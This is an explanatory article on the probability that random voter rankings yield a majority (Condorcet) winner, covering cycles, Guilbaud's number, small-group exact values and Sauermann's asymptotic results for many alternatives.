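# Random preferences and the absence of a majority winner

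## What is a majority winner, and what does it mean to draw preferences at random?

In social choice theory, a majority winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. It is more commonly called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher who argued in the 1780s that a group should choose such an alternative whenever one exists. Condorcet also found that there may not be one, because even with three voters and three alternatives, majority preferences can form a cycle in which every alternative loses to another. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, economists and political scientists have tried to work out how likely it is that no majority winner exists, usually by assuming that voters rank the alternatives at random.

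### Rankings, majorities and cycles

A group of m voters chooses among n alternatives, such as candidates, policies or flats to rent. Each voter has a ranking, which orders all the alternatives from best to worst without ties. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2011), in *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence*, split this assumption into two parts. Preferences are complete if the voter prefers one alternative to the other in every pair, and transitive if a voter who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Three alternatives allow six rankings, and n alternatives allow n! (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, so someone who slightly prefers a to b counts the same as someone who strongly prefers a to b.

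A preference profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. Majority rule turns a profile into a group preference by comparing the alternatives two at a time: a beats b if more than half of the voters rank a above b. The majority relation records the results for all n(n−1)/2 pairs of the n alternatives. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats all n−1 others. There can be at most one, because two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other.

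The smallest example without a winner looks like this:

| Place in the ranking | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b. Voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one, and the three alternatives form a majority cycle. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other one. Voting in stages does not solve the problem. If a first meets b and the winner meets c, then c wins, but if b first meets c and the winner meets a, then a wins. The alternative that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

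Each of the three voters here has a transitive ranking, and the circle appears only when the rankings are combined by majority vote. Condorcet's example of 1785, which Gehrlein and Lepelley reproduce, had 60 voters: 23 with the ranking abc, 17 with bca, 10 with cab, 8 with cba and 2 with bac. In that example, a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. Condorcet called this a "contradictory system".

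There can be a majority winner even when some of the alternatives form a cycle. With four alternatives, a can beat b, c and d while those three beat one another in a circle. Condorcet thought a cycle below the winner harmless if the group needs to choose only one alternative. If no pair ties, though, the absence of a winner does imply a cycle. Every alternative then loses to another, so we can start with any alternative and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the list is finite, we must eventually return to an alternative we have already visited, which completes a cycle. With three alternatives and no ties, there is a cycle exactly when there is no winner.

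### Why an odd number of voters gives a tournament

The usual way to avoid ties is to assume an odd number of voters, m = 2k−1. Every voter has a strict ranking, so each voter prefers one alternative in any pair to the other. One alternative therefore gets at least k votes and the other at most k−1, so exactly one of them beats the other. Mathematicians call a relation with this property a tournament, by analogy with a round-robin competition in which everyone plays everyone else once and no game ends in a draw.

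This can fail when the number of voters is even. For example, two voters with opposite rankings tie on every pair. The difference matters less in large electorates, because the probability of a tie on a given pair shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) takes this point from earlier work.

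So every profile with an odd number of voters produces a tournament, and every tournament comes from some profile. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, quotes a stronger theorem that Debord proved in 1987. If we choose a winner and a margin of victory for every pair, some profile produces exactly those results, provided the margins are all odd or all even. Often only a few voters are needed. In random tests, *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) found no tournament that needed more than five voters. But five voters can't produce every tournament when n is large enough, because the number of tournaments grows faster with n than the number of profiles that five voters can have.

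### Two ways to draw at random

A culture is a probability distribution over rankings, and in a random election each voter draws a ranking from it independently. Gehrlein and Lepelley picture an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a possible ranking and the proportions of the colours match the culture's probabilities. Each voter draws a ball, notes its colour, and puts it back before the next voter draws.

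In the impartial culture, each voter's ranking is drawn independently, and all n! rankings of the n alternatives are equally likely. No alternative is favoured, and no pair of alternatives is more likely than another to be ranked close together. With three alternatives and three voters, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

Nobody takes this model as a description of real voters, and *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) calls it "highly unrealistic". It is useful as a benchmark because it gives the rate at which majority rule fails when nothing in the voters' opinions makes them more likely to agree. Researchers can then compare other electorates with that rate and ask why they do better or worse.

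The uniform random tournament has no voters. For each pair of alternatives, a fair coin toss decides which one beats the other. Fey, in *Choosing from a Large Tournament*, notes that this is the same as picking one tournament from the full list with equal probability. With n alternatives there are n(n−1)/2 tosses, and each of the 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sequences of heads and tails gives a different tournament. The model predates most of its uses in voting theory, and *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) traces the study of large random tournaments back to Moon and Moser in 1962.

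The two models differ even with three alternatives, although a beats b with probability exactly one half in both (for the impartial culture, when m is odd). Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs gives eight equally likely tournaments. Six are transitive, one for each possible ranking of the alternatives, and two are cycles, one in each direction, so a cycle has probability 1/4. With three impartial-culture voters, a cycle appears in only 12 of the 216 profiles, a probability of about 0.056.

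The reason is that a voter's opinions on different pairs are correlated. Harrison-Trainor measures this by scoring a voter +1 for preferring a to b and −1 for the reverse, and scoring a against c the same way. The two scores agree when a is first or last among the three, as in four of the six rankings, and disagree when a is in the middle, as in the other two. The average product of the scores is therefore 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3, whereas it would be 0 if each preference were an independent coin flip. So an alternative that does well in one contest tends to do well in its others. In a cycle of three, each alternative must win once and lose once, and the correlation makes such mixed results rarer.

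The margin of a over b is the sum of the voters' scores, so its correlation with the margin of a over c stays at 1/3 however many voters there are. With three alternatives, the chance of a cycle rises as the electorate grows, but it levels off near 0.088, well below 1/4.

The gap widens with more alternatives. In a uniform random tournament, a given alternative wins all its n−1 contests with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Since there is at most one Condorcet winner, these probabilities add, and a winner exists with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹. For ten alternatives, that is about 0.02. In the impartial culture with ten alternatives and a very large electorate, the probability is about 0.51, according to Harrison-Trainor's table of known values.

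With few voters, random preferences also differ from coin tosses in which tournaments they can produce. Three voters who rank twenty alternatives have (20!)³ possible profiles, roughly 1.4 × 10⁵⁵, while there are about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ tournaments on twenty alternatives. Even if every profile led to a different tournament, three voters could not produce more than 99 percent of the tournaments, whereas coin tosses are equally likely to produce any of them. Harrison-Trainor proves that, for any fixed set of alternatives, every tournament has a positive probability in the impartial culture once there are enough voters, and that this probability does not approach zero as more voters are added. The two methods then differ only in how likely they make each tournament.

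Theorists still often use the coin-toss model, mainly because independent coins are much easier to analyze. Fey proves results about it and conjectures that similar ones hold for random rankings, but notes the obstacle that the majority results for different pairs are no longer independent with rankings. A theorem about uniform random tournaments therefore does not automatically apply to voters, even impartial ones.

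### "With high probability", and three different limits

Many results in this field hold "with high probability", which means that the probability of the event tends to 1 as the number of alternatives, n, grows. Fey uses "almost all tournaments" to mean the same thing. For instance, a uniform random tournament has no Condorcet winner with high probability, because n/2ⁿ⁻¹ tends to 0. Exceptions may still occur at any given n, and one cannot tell from the limit alone how large n must be before they become rare. In this example they are already rare at twenty alternatives, where about one draw in 26,000 has a winner.

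If each of n alternatives has some property with probability close to 1, it does not follow that all n are likely to have it, because a longer list offers more chances for an exception. To reach that stronger conclusion, one has to show that the chance of an exception for a single alternative shrinks faster than 1/n. The chance that a given alternative loses no contest is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks much faster than 1/n.

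The only size that can grow in a uniform random tournament is the number of candidates, n. A random profile also has a number of voters, m, so "a large election" may mean one with many candidates, many voters, or both.

The first case has many voters and a fixed list of alternatives, as in most political elections. In Boehmer and colleagues' classification of the elections that computer scientists simulate, the political class has between 2 and 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) notes that in the impartial culture with any fixed number n of alternatives, three or more, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1 as the number of voters grows. For three alternatives the limit is about 0.912.

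Sauermann focuses mainly on a fixed group choosing from a growing list of alternatives, such as a few friends choosing among all the holiday rentals on a large website. For any fixed odd number of voters, three or more, the probability of a majority winner in the impartial culture tends to 0 as the number of alternatives grows. What happens in "large elections" therefore depends on whether there are many voters or many alternatives. A majority winner probably exists with a million voters and three alternatives, but almost certainly does not if those numbers are swapped.

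When the number of voters, m, and the number of alternatives, n, both grow, the answer may depend on how they grow. May (1971) took the limits in turn, first letting m go to infinity for each fixed n and only then increasing n. Caizergues and colleagues, who keep the number of alternatives fixed, set this double limit aside as a separate problem that needs very different calculations. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, instead lets m and n grow together, on the condition that m grows much faster than n⁴. This describes a huge electorate and a moderately long list, since n⁴ is 10,000 for ten alternatives and 100 million for a hundred. Pittel explains that this case is difficult because the usual method for large electorates approximates the voters' choices by a normal distribution in n! dimensions. That works when n is fixed, but as n grows, so does the number of dimensions,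 which exceeds 3.6 million at ten alternatives.

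## How often is there no winner among a few alternatives?

We can find the 12 cyclic profiles of three voters and three alternatives without listing the other 204. In one of the two possible cycles, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each result requires at least two votes, so the cycle requires at least six. A voter with a transitive ranking can support at most two of the three results, because supporting all three would be a circular preference. Three voters can therefore supply at most six votes, so the cycle appears only if each voter supports two of the results and each result gets exactly two votes.

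The rankings that support two of the results are abc, bca and cab, and each opposes a different result. If two voters had the same ranking, the result they both oppose would get at most one vote. So each voter must have a different one of these three rankings, which can happen in 3! = 6 ways. The opposite cycle accounts for another six profiles. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216 = 1/18, and a Condorcet winner exists with probability 17/18, or about 0.944.

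With five voters, each result in a cycle needs three votes, or nine in all, and the voters can supply up to ten, one more than needed. Embar and Zeilberger, in *Counting Condorcet* (2022), found that 540 of the 6⁵ = 7,776 possible profiles are cyclic, or about 6.9 percent.

### The first calculations

Counting by hand soon becomes impractical, since five voters ranking four alternatives can produce almost eight million different profiles. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published the first general formula in 1952, for three alternatives as the number of voters grows without limit. Gehrlein (1983) notes in *Condorcet's Paradox* that Guilbaud stated it without proof. The formula may have been little more than an aside, since Hansen and Prince, who worked on the three-alternative case in 1973, cite a footnote in Guilbaud's article.

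In the mid-1960s several researchers estimated the probabilities by computer simulation, drawing random rankings and counting how often majority rule produced no winner. Exact values followed in July 1968, when *Behavioral Science* published two consecutive papers on the problem. Mark Garman and Morton Kamien wrote the first, which also looked at cultures they called "similar" and "antagonistic", and Richard Niemi and Herbert Weisberg wrote the second. DeMeyer and Plott had presented their own solution at a meeting in Chicago in 1966, but did not publish it until 1970, in *The Probability of a Cyclical Majority*. They acknowledge in a note that two other papers had by then independently solved part of the same problem.

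These calculations save work by ignoring who holds which ranking. With three alternatives, it is enough to know how many voters hold each of the six rankings. If those numbers are m₁ to m₆, the impartial culture produces them with probability

m! / (m₁! m₂! m₃! m₄! m₅! m₆!) × (1/6)ᵐ.

To find the chance of a cycle, we add up this expression over all the sets of numbers that produce one. For three voters there are only two, one for each direction of the cycle, and each contributes 6/216. Niemi and Weisberg pointed out a second simplification. Since there can be at most one winner and all the alternatives have the same chance of winning, the probability that a winner exists is n times the probability that a given alternative wins. We then need to record only which rivals each voter ranks above that alternative.

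DeMeyer and Plott also studied the harder question of how often majority rule puts all the alternatives in order, with no cycles even below a clear winner. For four alternatives, their formula is a sum with 24 indices, one for each possible ranking. Gehrlein calls it generally intractable even on a fast computer, and reports that it yielded only two probabilities of a complete order, 0.8298 for three voters and 0.7896 for five.

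Their approach was more productive when the number of voters, rather than the number of alternatives, was small. With three voters, a is the winner exactly when no rival stands above it in two of the rankings. Suppose that i rivals stand above a in the first voter's ranking and j others in the second's. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein adapted earlier formulas by DeMeyer and Plott and by Robert May to show that a winner exists with probability

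Σ (n−1−i)! (n−1−j)! / [n! (n−1−i−j)! (i+j+1)],

where the sum runs over all i and j, from zero upwards, that add up to at most n−1. For three alternatives there are six terms, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/18, and they add up to the 17/18 that we found by hand. The number of terms grows only with the square of n, and Gehrlein and Fishburn took their calculations for three voters as far as 449 alternatives.

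### Guilbaud's number

For a large electorate, we can use a normal approximation instead of counting. As before, a's margins over b and c are each a sum of the voters' scores of +1 or −1. Each score has mean 0 and variance 1, and the voters choose independently, so each margin has mean 0 and variance m. The correlation between the two margins is 1/3 for any number of voters, as we saw earlier.

As m grows, the two margins, each divided by √m, approach a pair of normally distributed variables, X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation 1/3. This follows from the central limit theorem, which concerns sums of many independent random quantities. Alternative a wins when X and Y are both positive.

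A little geometry gives the probability of that. We can write X = U and Y = U/3 + (√8/3)V, where U and V are independent standard normal variables. Plotted as a point in the plane, (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The chance that it falls in a wedge with its tip at the origin is therefore the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. The points with X positive fill one half of the plane, those with Y positive fill another half, and the overlap is a wedge. If X and Y were uncorrelated, the wedge would be a right angle. A correlation of r widens it by arcsin r, so both variables are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a result known as Sheppard's theorem. With r = 1/3 the wedge measures about 109.5 degrees and the probability is about 0.3041. Any of the three alternatives may be the winner, so the probability that one exists is

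3(1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π) ≈ 0.9123.

This is Guilbaud's number. With independent coin tosses, the correlation would be 0 and the same formula would give 3/4, so the extra 19.5 degrees accounts for the whole difference between the two models.

The answer for four alternatives follows from the one for three. Let p be the probability that a beats two particular rivals, and q the probability that it beats all three of b, c and d. Reversing every voter's ranking turns all of a's victories into defeats, and the reversed profile is just as likely as the original, so q is also the probability that a loses to all three. By inclusion and exclusion, the probability of losing to all three equals 1 minus the chance of beating each rival, plus the chance of beating each pair, minus the chance of beating all three. This gives q = 1 − 3/2 + 3p − q, so 4q = 2(3p) − 1. Since 3p is the probability of a winner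 among three alternatives and 4q is the probability among four, the second is twice the first, minus one.

May published this rule in 1971 and Fishburn proved it two years later. It holds for every odd number of voters. For three voters it turns 17/18 into 8/9, and as the electorate grows without limit it turns 0.9123 into 0.8245. Gehrlein and Fishburn later found similar rules for every even number of alternatives, but these require the values for smaller odd numbers of alternatives, which still have to be computed directly.

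Niemi and Weisberg's formula covers any number n of alternatives. In a very large electorate, the probability of a winner is n times the probability that n−1 normal variables are all positive when each pair has correlation 1/3. Ruben had already computed these probabilities for up to 49 variables in 1954, in a study unrelated to voting. As Caizergues and colleagues recall, the calculation reduces to a single integral. Each of alternative a's margins behaves like the sum of one part common to all of a's contests and one part specific to the rival, so the contests are independent once the common part is fixed.

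### The chance of a winner for small numbers

In *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Maassen and Bezembinder used a similar method for small groups. They let each voter give every alternative a random score between 0 and 1 and rank the alternatives by score, which makes all rankings equally likely. Given the voters' scores for *a*, its contests with its rivals are independent. This let them calculate exact fractions for three to six voters, and those for odd groups agree with the ones Garman and Kamien published in 1968. The table combines the exact fractions with the large-electorate values that Harrison-Trainor lists.

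| Alternatives (n) | 3 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters | 6 voters | Large-electorate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.444 | 0.931 | 0.509 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.342 | 0.861 | 0.400 | 0.825 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.277 | 0.800 | 0.328 | 0.749 |
| 6 | 0.798 | 0.232 | 0.749 | 0.277 | 0.685 |
| 7 | 0.761 | 0.199 | 0.704 | 0.240 | 0.631 |
| 8 | 0.729 | 0.174 | 0.666 | 0.211 | 0.585 |
| 9 | 0.701 | 0.155 | 0.632 | 0.188 | 0.545 |
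| 10 | 0.676 | 0.139 | 0.603 | 0.169 | 0.511 |

When the number of voters is odd, adding voters makes a winner less likely, but only slightly if there are few alternatives. Going from three voters to an unlimited number lowers the probability of a winner by about three percentage points with three alternatives and about sixteen with ten. Adding alternatives lowers it much more. In a large electorate, the probability falls from 0.912 with three alternatives to 0.511 with ten and, according to Gehrlein's table, to 0.270 with twenty-five.

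Numbers like these suggest that the chance of a winner falls with every added alternative and that it tends to zero. These are separate conjectures, since a probability could keep falling and still level off above zero. May proved in 1971 that the chance tends to zero. The claim that every added alternative lowers it is harder to prove than one might expect, because a new alternative can work in either direction. It may beat the existing winner, but it may also beat everything in a set that had no winner. Jerry Kelly, building on work by Duncan Black, conjectured in 1974 that the chance always falls. Fishburn, Gehrlein and Eric Maskin proved this for three voters in 1979.

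The columns for four and six voters are much lower because of ties. A Condorcet winner has to beat every rival outright, which takes three votes out of four or four out of six. Two voters produce a winner only if they have the same favourite, which happens with probability 1/n.

### How fast the probabilities approach their limits

Embar and Zeilberger found a way to count exactly the cyclic profiles for three alternatives, even with thousands of voters. The argument from the three-voter case helps explain their method. With m = 2k−1 voters, each of the three results in a cycle needs k votes, so the cycle needs 3k. Each voter can give at most two, for a total of at most 4k−2, which leaves a slack of k−2.

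That slack of k−2 units can be divided among six places. Three are the rankings that support only one of the cycle's results, and each voter who holds one of them uses one unit. The other three are the surplus votes for each of the cycle's three results. Embar and Zeilberger proved that each way of dividing the units corresponds to exactly one way of distributing the voters over the rankings. With three voters the slack is zero, so each direction of the cycle has just one distribution.

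From this they obtained a recurrence, a rule for calculating each count from the previous three. The first four counts are 12, 540, 21,000 and 785,820 cyclic profiles, for three, five, seven and nine voters. The probability of a cycle is about 0.08731 with 199 voters and about 0.087736 with 19,999 voters, where the count has 15,562 digits. The limit is about 0.087740. With a hundred times as many voters, the gap to the limit is about a hundred times smaller, as we would expect if it shrinks like 1/m.

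Caizergues and colleagues proved in 2025 that the gap shrinks at least this fast for odd electorates, with any fixed number of alternatives, and that it shrinks more slowly for even ones. Their method encodes one voter's ranking in a polynomial. Take c as the alternative of interest. Let the variable x mark a voter who prefers a to c, and let y mark one who prefers b to c. Two of the six rankings put c first, one puts only a above it, one puts only b above it, and two put both above it. In the impartial culture, this gives

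P(x, y) = 1/3 + x/6 + y/6 + xy/3.

Raising P(x, y) to the mth power combines m voters, so the coefficient of xⁱyʲ in P(x, y)ᵐ is the probability that exactly i of them prefer a to c and exactly j prefer b to c. With three voters, c wins if i and j are each 0 or 1. The coefficients for these four cases are 1/27, 1/18, 1/18 and 1/6, which add up to 17/54. Any of the three alternatives could be the winner, so the probability that there is a winner is three times this, which is 17/18 again.

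With many voters there are too many coefficients to add up one by one, so Caizergues and colleagues write the sum as an integral along closed paths in the complex plane. Because P is raised to a high power, nearly all of the integral comes from the neighbourhood of a single point, called the saddle point. Expanding around this point gives both the limit and the corrections to it. In the impartial culture the saddle point is x = y = 1, which corresponds to c receiving half of the votes on average against each rival. The integral also contains the factors 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−y), which add up the coefficients. These factors become infinite at the saddle point, so the path has to bend slightly around it.

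The expansion has the form

limit + A/√m + terms of order 1/m.

A is zero for odd m and negative for even m. With three alternatives, the formula gives A ≈ −1.2 for the probability that a winner exists. The first two terms come to about 0.79 with 100 voters, while the probability with 101 voters is about 0.91. With 10,000 voters, the probability is still about one percentage point below the limit. Ties explain the difference, because the chance that an even electorate splits equally on a given pair shrinks only like 1/√m, and a single tie prevents an alternative from beating all its rivals.

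### A winner may exist when there is also a cycle

From four alternatives on, a winner can stand above a cycle, so a winner is more likely than a complete order. The gap between the two probabilities is already visible in DeMeyer and Plott's values for four alternatives:

| Alternatives | Voters | A winner exists | No cycle at all | A winner with a cycle below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.8889 | 0.8298 | 0.059 |
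| 4 | 5 | 0.8611 | 0.7896 | 0.072 |
| 4 | very many | 0.8245 | 0.7395 | 0.085 |
| 5 | very many | 0.7486 | 0.527 | 0.222 |

Gehrlein and Fishburn calculated the 0.7395 probability of a complete order in 1978. If a and b each beat both c and d, there can be no cycle, whichever wins between a and b and between c and d. Conversely, any complete order of four alternatives has exactly one top pair whose members each beat both of the others. There are six possible top pairs, so the probability of a complete order is six times the probability that a and b each beat both c and d. The latter probability involves only four contests instead of six, and statisticians already knew how to calculate it.

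In a large electorate, four alternatives have no winner with probability 0.1755. In about half of these cases (probability 0.085), three alternatives form a cycle and all beat the fourth. This is exactly as likely as a winner above a cycle of three, because reversing every ranking turns one pattern into the other. In the other cases without a winner (probability 0.090), all four alternatives lie on one cycle.

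A complete order is also more easily lost than a winner as alternatives are added. A new alternative can create a winner where there was none, but it cannot remove a cycle among the existing alternatives. Kelly proved in 1974 that in the impartial culture, with three or more voters, each added alternative lowers the chance of a complete order. With five alternatives and a large electorate, there is a winner about three-quarters of the time but a complete order only a little more than half the time.

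## Why does the chance of a winner vanish when a fixed group faces many alternatives?

Garman and Kamien conjectured, as did DeMeyer and Plott, that the chance of a winner falls to zero for any fixed group of three or more voters as the number of alternatives grows. May (1971) proved this in *Some mathematical remarks on the paradox of voting* and found the rate for three voters. When the number of alternatives, n, is large, a winner exists with probability close to 2.78/√n, so the chance halves when n quadruples. May noted that small groups approach the limit very slowly. For three voters, the formula gives a one percent chance at about 77,500 alternatives.

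For larger groups he had only an upper bound. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) summarises the bound as saying that, for any fixed number of voters from three upwards, the chance falls at least as fast as 1/√n. It might fall faster, and for the next fifty years nobody knew the true rate for five voters.

Sauermann settled the question in 2022 for every odd group. In her example of friends choosing a holiday rental, 2k−1 friends with impartial preferences have a majority winner among n rentals with probability

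C_k × n^(−(k−1)/k) + an error of at most a constant times (ln n)^(1/k) / n.

Here C_k is a positive number that depends only on k. With three friends, k = 2 and the exponent is 1/2, as May found. The exponent is 2/3 for five friends and 3/4 for seven.

### Replacing rankings with numbers

Sauermann's proof uses the same random scores that Maassen and Bezembinder used to calculate their exact fractions. Each voter gives every alternative a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then ranks the alternatives by number, here with the lowest first.

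A voter's number for an alternative indicates roughly where the alternative ranks on that voter's list. If the number is 0.03, each rival has a 3 percent chance of getting a lower number, so about 3 percent of the rivals rank above the alternative.

If we fix the numbers x₁, x₂, …, x₂ₖ₋₁ that the voters give to one alternative, a, then voter i ranks each rival above a with probability xᵢ, and a's contests with its rivals become independent of each other.

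Let Q be the probability that a given rival beats a, which means that at least k of the 2k−1 voters put the rival first. We can call Q the loss rate of a. It depends only on a's numbers. Alternative a has to survive n−1 independent contests, which it does with probability (1−Q)ⁿ⁻¹. To get the chance that any winner exists, we average this over all possible numbers and, as before, multiply by n:

P(winner) = n ∫ (1−Q)ⁿ⁻¹ dx₁ … dx₂ₖ₋₁, with each xᵢ running from 0 to 1.

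This formula is exact for any length of list. With one voter, Q is simply x, and the integral of (1−x)ⁿ⁻¹ is 1/n, so the formula gives 1, as it should. With three voters whose numbers for a are x, y and z, a rival needs two of the three votes, so

Q = xy + xz + yz − 2xyz.

For three alternatives, the integral of (1−Q)² comes to 17/54, and three times that is the 17/18 that we found earlier by counting profiles.

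### How good does a winner have to be?

Suppose there are 1,001 alternatives. An alternative with a loss rate of 1 percent wins all 1,000 of its contests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With a loss rate of 0.1 percent, the probability is 0.37. So nearly all of the integral comes from alternatives whose loss rate is around 1/n or lower, and the chance of a winner depends on how often random numbers produce a loss rate that low.

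Such an alternative needs mostly small numbers. For a rival to beat a, some set of k voters must all rank the rival above a, and the probability that a particular set does so is the product of its members' numbers. When the numbers are small, Q is approximately the sum of these products over all sets of k voters, which is the k-th elementary symmetric polynomial, σₖ. For three voters, σ₂ = xy + xz + yz, and for five voters, σ₃ is a sum of ten products of three numbers each.

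The sum is slightly too large because it counts a rival more than once if more than k voters prefer it. This requires at least k+1 unlikely preferences at once, so the excess is small compared with σₖ. Sauermann proves that the excess is at most a constant times σₖ^((k+1)/k). For example, if three voters all give a the number 0.03, σ₂ is 0.0027 and Q is about 0.00265.

The exponent now follows from counting volume. If all of a's numbers are of size s, then σₖ is of size sᵏ. For a loss rate of about 1/n, s has to be about n^(−1/k). The probability that all 2k−1 numbers are that small is of order

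s^(2k−1) = n^(−(2k−1)/k).

Each of the n alternatives has this chance. Multiplying by n raises the exponent by one, from −(2k−1)/k to −(k−1)/k, which is the exponent in the theorem.

To find the constant, Sauermann measures the numbers in units of n^(−1/k), writing xᵢ = zᵢ / n^(1/k). This turns σₖ(x) into σₖ(z)/n. For large n, (1 − σₖ(z)/n)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to exp(−σₖ(z)), and the upper limit for each zᵢ, which is n^(1/k), goes to infinity. What remains is

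C_k = ∫ exp(−σₖ(z₁, …, z₂ₖ₋₁)) dz₁ … dz₂ₖ₋₁, with each zᵢ running from 0 to infinity.

It isn't obvious that this integral is finite, because an alternative can rank low on one voter's list and still win if it does very well on the others, so σₖ can stay small even when one of the zᵢ is huge. Sauermann shows that such cases are rare enough to keep the integral finite. If one of the zᵢ equals a large number t, then σₖ₋₁ of the remaining 2k−2 can be no larger than about 1/t, which limits them to a volume proportional to 1/t². The area under 1/t² from 1 to infinity is finite, so the integral is too. The proof, by induction on k, gives the upper bound ((2k−1)!)², which is very loose. For three voters it is 36, about thirteen times the true value.

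The error term has three sources. Sauermann separates the alternatives with a loss rate above 2 ln n/(n−1). Each survives with probability at most 1/n², so together they add at most 1/n to the answer. For the rest, replacing Q with σₖ causes a relative error of order (ln n / n)^(1/k), which becomes (ln n)^(1/k)/n when multiplied by the main term. Letting the zᵢ run to infinity adds another error of order 1/n.

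### The case of three voters

With one voter, the constant should be 1 and the exponent 0, because a single ranking always has a top alternative. The formulas give both values, with C₁ equal to the integral of e⁻ᶻ from zero to infinity, which is 1.

With three voters, we need the integral of exp(−(xy + xz + yz)) over all positive x, y and z. Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, worked it out while studying a problem about databases. They change to the variables u = yz, v = xz and w = xy, so that the exponent becomes −(u + v + w). The volume element dx dy dz becomes du dv dw / (2√(uvw)), and the triple integral splits into three equal factors:

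C₂ = ½ (∫ e⁻ᵘ/√u du)³ = ½ (√π)³ = π^(3/2)/2 ≈ 2.784.

This is the constant in May's result. It gives a probability of about 0.28 for 100 alternatives and 0.028 for 10,000.

The main term is inaccurate for short lists, and it exceeds 1 for up to seven alternatives. Taking the same calculation one step further gives a correction of −2/n, which is the sum of two parts. The integral for C₂ runs to infinity, but the numbers cannot exceed 1, so cutting off the excess subtracts 3/n. Leaving the term −2xyz out of Q overstated the loss rate, and restoring it adds 1/n. The table compares the main term and the corrected version with Maassen and Bezembinder's exact values for three voters.

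| Alternatives | Exact chance of a winner | Main term, 2.784/√n | Main term minus 2/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.944 | 1.607 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 1.245 | 0.845 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.880 | 0.680 |
| 100 | – | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| 10,000 | – | 0.0278 | 0.0276 |

The corrected formula is within about 0.005 of the exact value even for three alternatives, so the true probability for 100 alternatives is closer to 0.26 than to 0.28.

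Most of these winners are compromises. An alternative wins if two of the three voters rank it first, but with 100 alternatives the probability of this is only about 0.03. In nearly nine-tenths of the cases with a winner, at most one voter ranks the winner first, and it wins because no single rival is above it on two of the three lists.

### Why more voters make a winner rarer

The exponent (k−1)/k approaches 1 as the group grows. The table shows the effect of this when the list becomes ten times as long. Its last column gives the rank, out of 10,000, that an alternative would need on every voter's list to have a loss rate of one in 10,000.

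| Voters | Exponent | A list ten times as long divides the chance by about | Place needed on every list, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 3.2 | 58 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 4.6 | 218 |
| 7 | 3/4 | 5.6 | 422 |
| 9 | 4/5 | 6.3 | 629 |

In a larger group, an alternative doesn't have to rank as high on each list, because a rival needs more votes to beat it. But it has to rank fairly high on more independent lists, and this second effect is stronger. The probability that a given alternative has a loss rate below 1/n is exactly 1/n for one voter, but only of order n^(−3/2) for three and n^(−5/3) for five.

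The chance of a winner also depends on how much the alternatives differ in their win rates, where an alternative's win rate is 1−Q. The average win rate is 1/2, because every contest has one winner and one loser. The chance that a winner exists is n times the average of the win rate raised to the power n−1. When n is large, that average depends almost entirely on the few alternatives with a win rate very close to 1. With a single voter, win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.289. The standard deviation falls to 0.255 with three voters and 0.245 with five. Each voter's list is an independent draw, so a high place on one list counts for less as the number of lists grows, and fewer alternatives stand out. In the coin-toss model, every alternative has a win rate of exactly 1/2, so a winner is much rarer.

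The exponents alone don't prove that a larger group always has a smaller chance of a winner, because the constants C_k also change with k and the theorem describes only long lists. In *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, Kim and Shin (2026) proved that adding two voters to any odd group strictly lowers the chance when there are three or more alternatives. They also proved that adding one alternative strictly lowers it for any odd group of three or more voters. Kelly had conjectured both results.

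To compare a group of 2k−1 voters with one of 2k+1, Kim and Shin start from the group of 2k voters between them, where a contest between a and a rival can end in a tie. Removing or adding a voter breaks the tie, and on average either change goes in a's favour half the time. Kim and Shin show that a's chance of a favourable break varies more when a voter leaves than when one joins. Raising to the power n−1 turns this extra variation into a larger probability that a winner exists in the smaller group.

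Even groups, in which ties can also prevent a winner, have a different exponent. According to Liu and colleagues, the chance falls like 1/n for every even group of four or more, up to logarithmic factors. With four voters, an alternative lacks a majority over a rival if two voters prefer the rival, so the alternative's four numbers each need to be around n^(−1/2), which has probability of order n⁻². Any of the n alternatives could be the winner, so the total chance is of order 1/n. Maassen and Bezembinder's exact values for four voters already follow this pattern on short lists, at about 1.3/n for three alternatives and 1.4/n for ten.

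### Would it help to require more than a majority?

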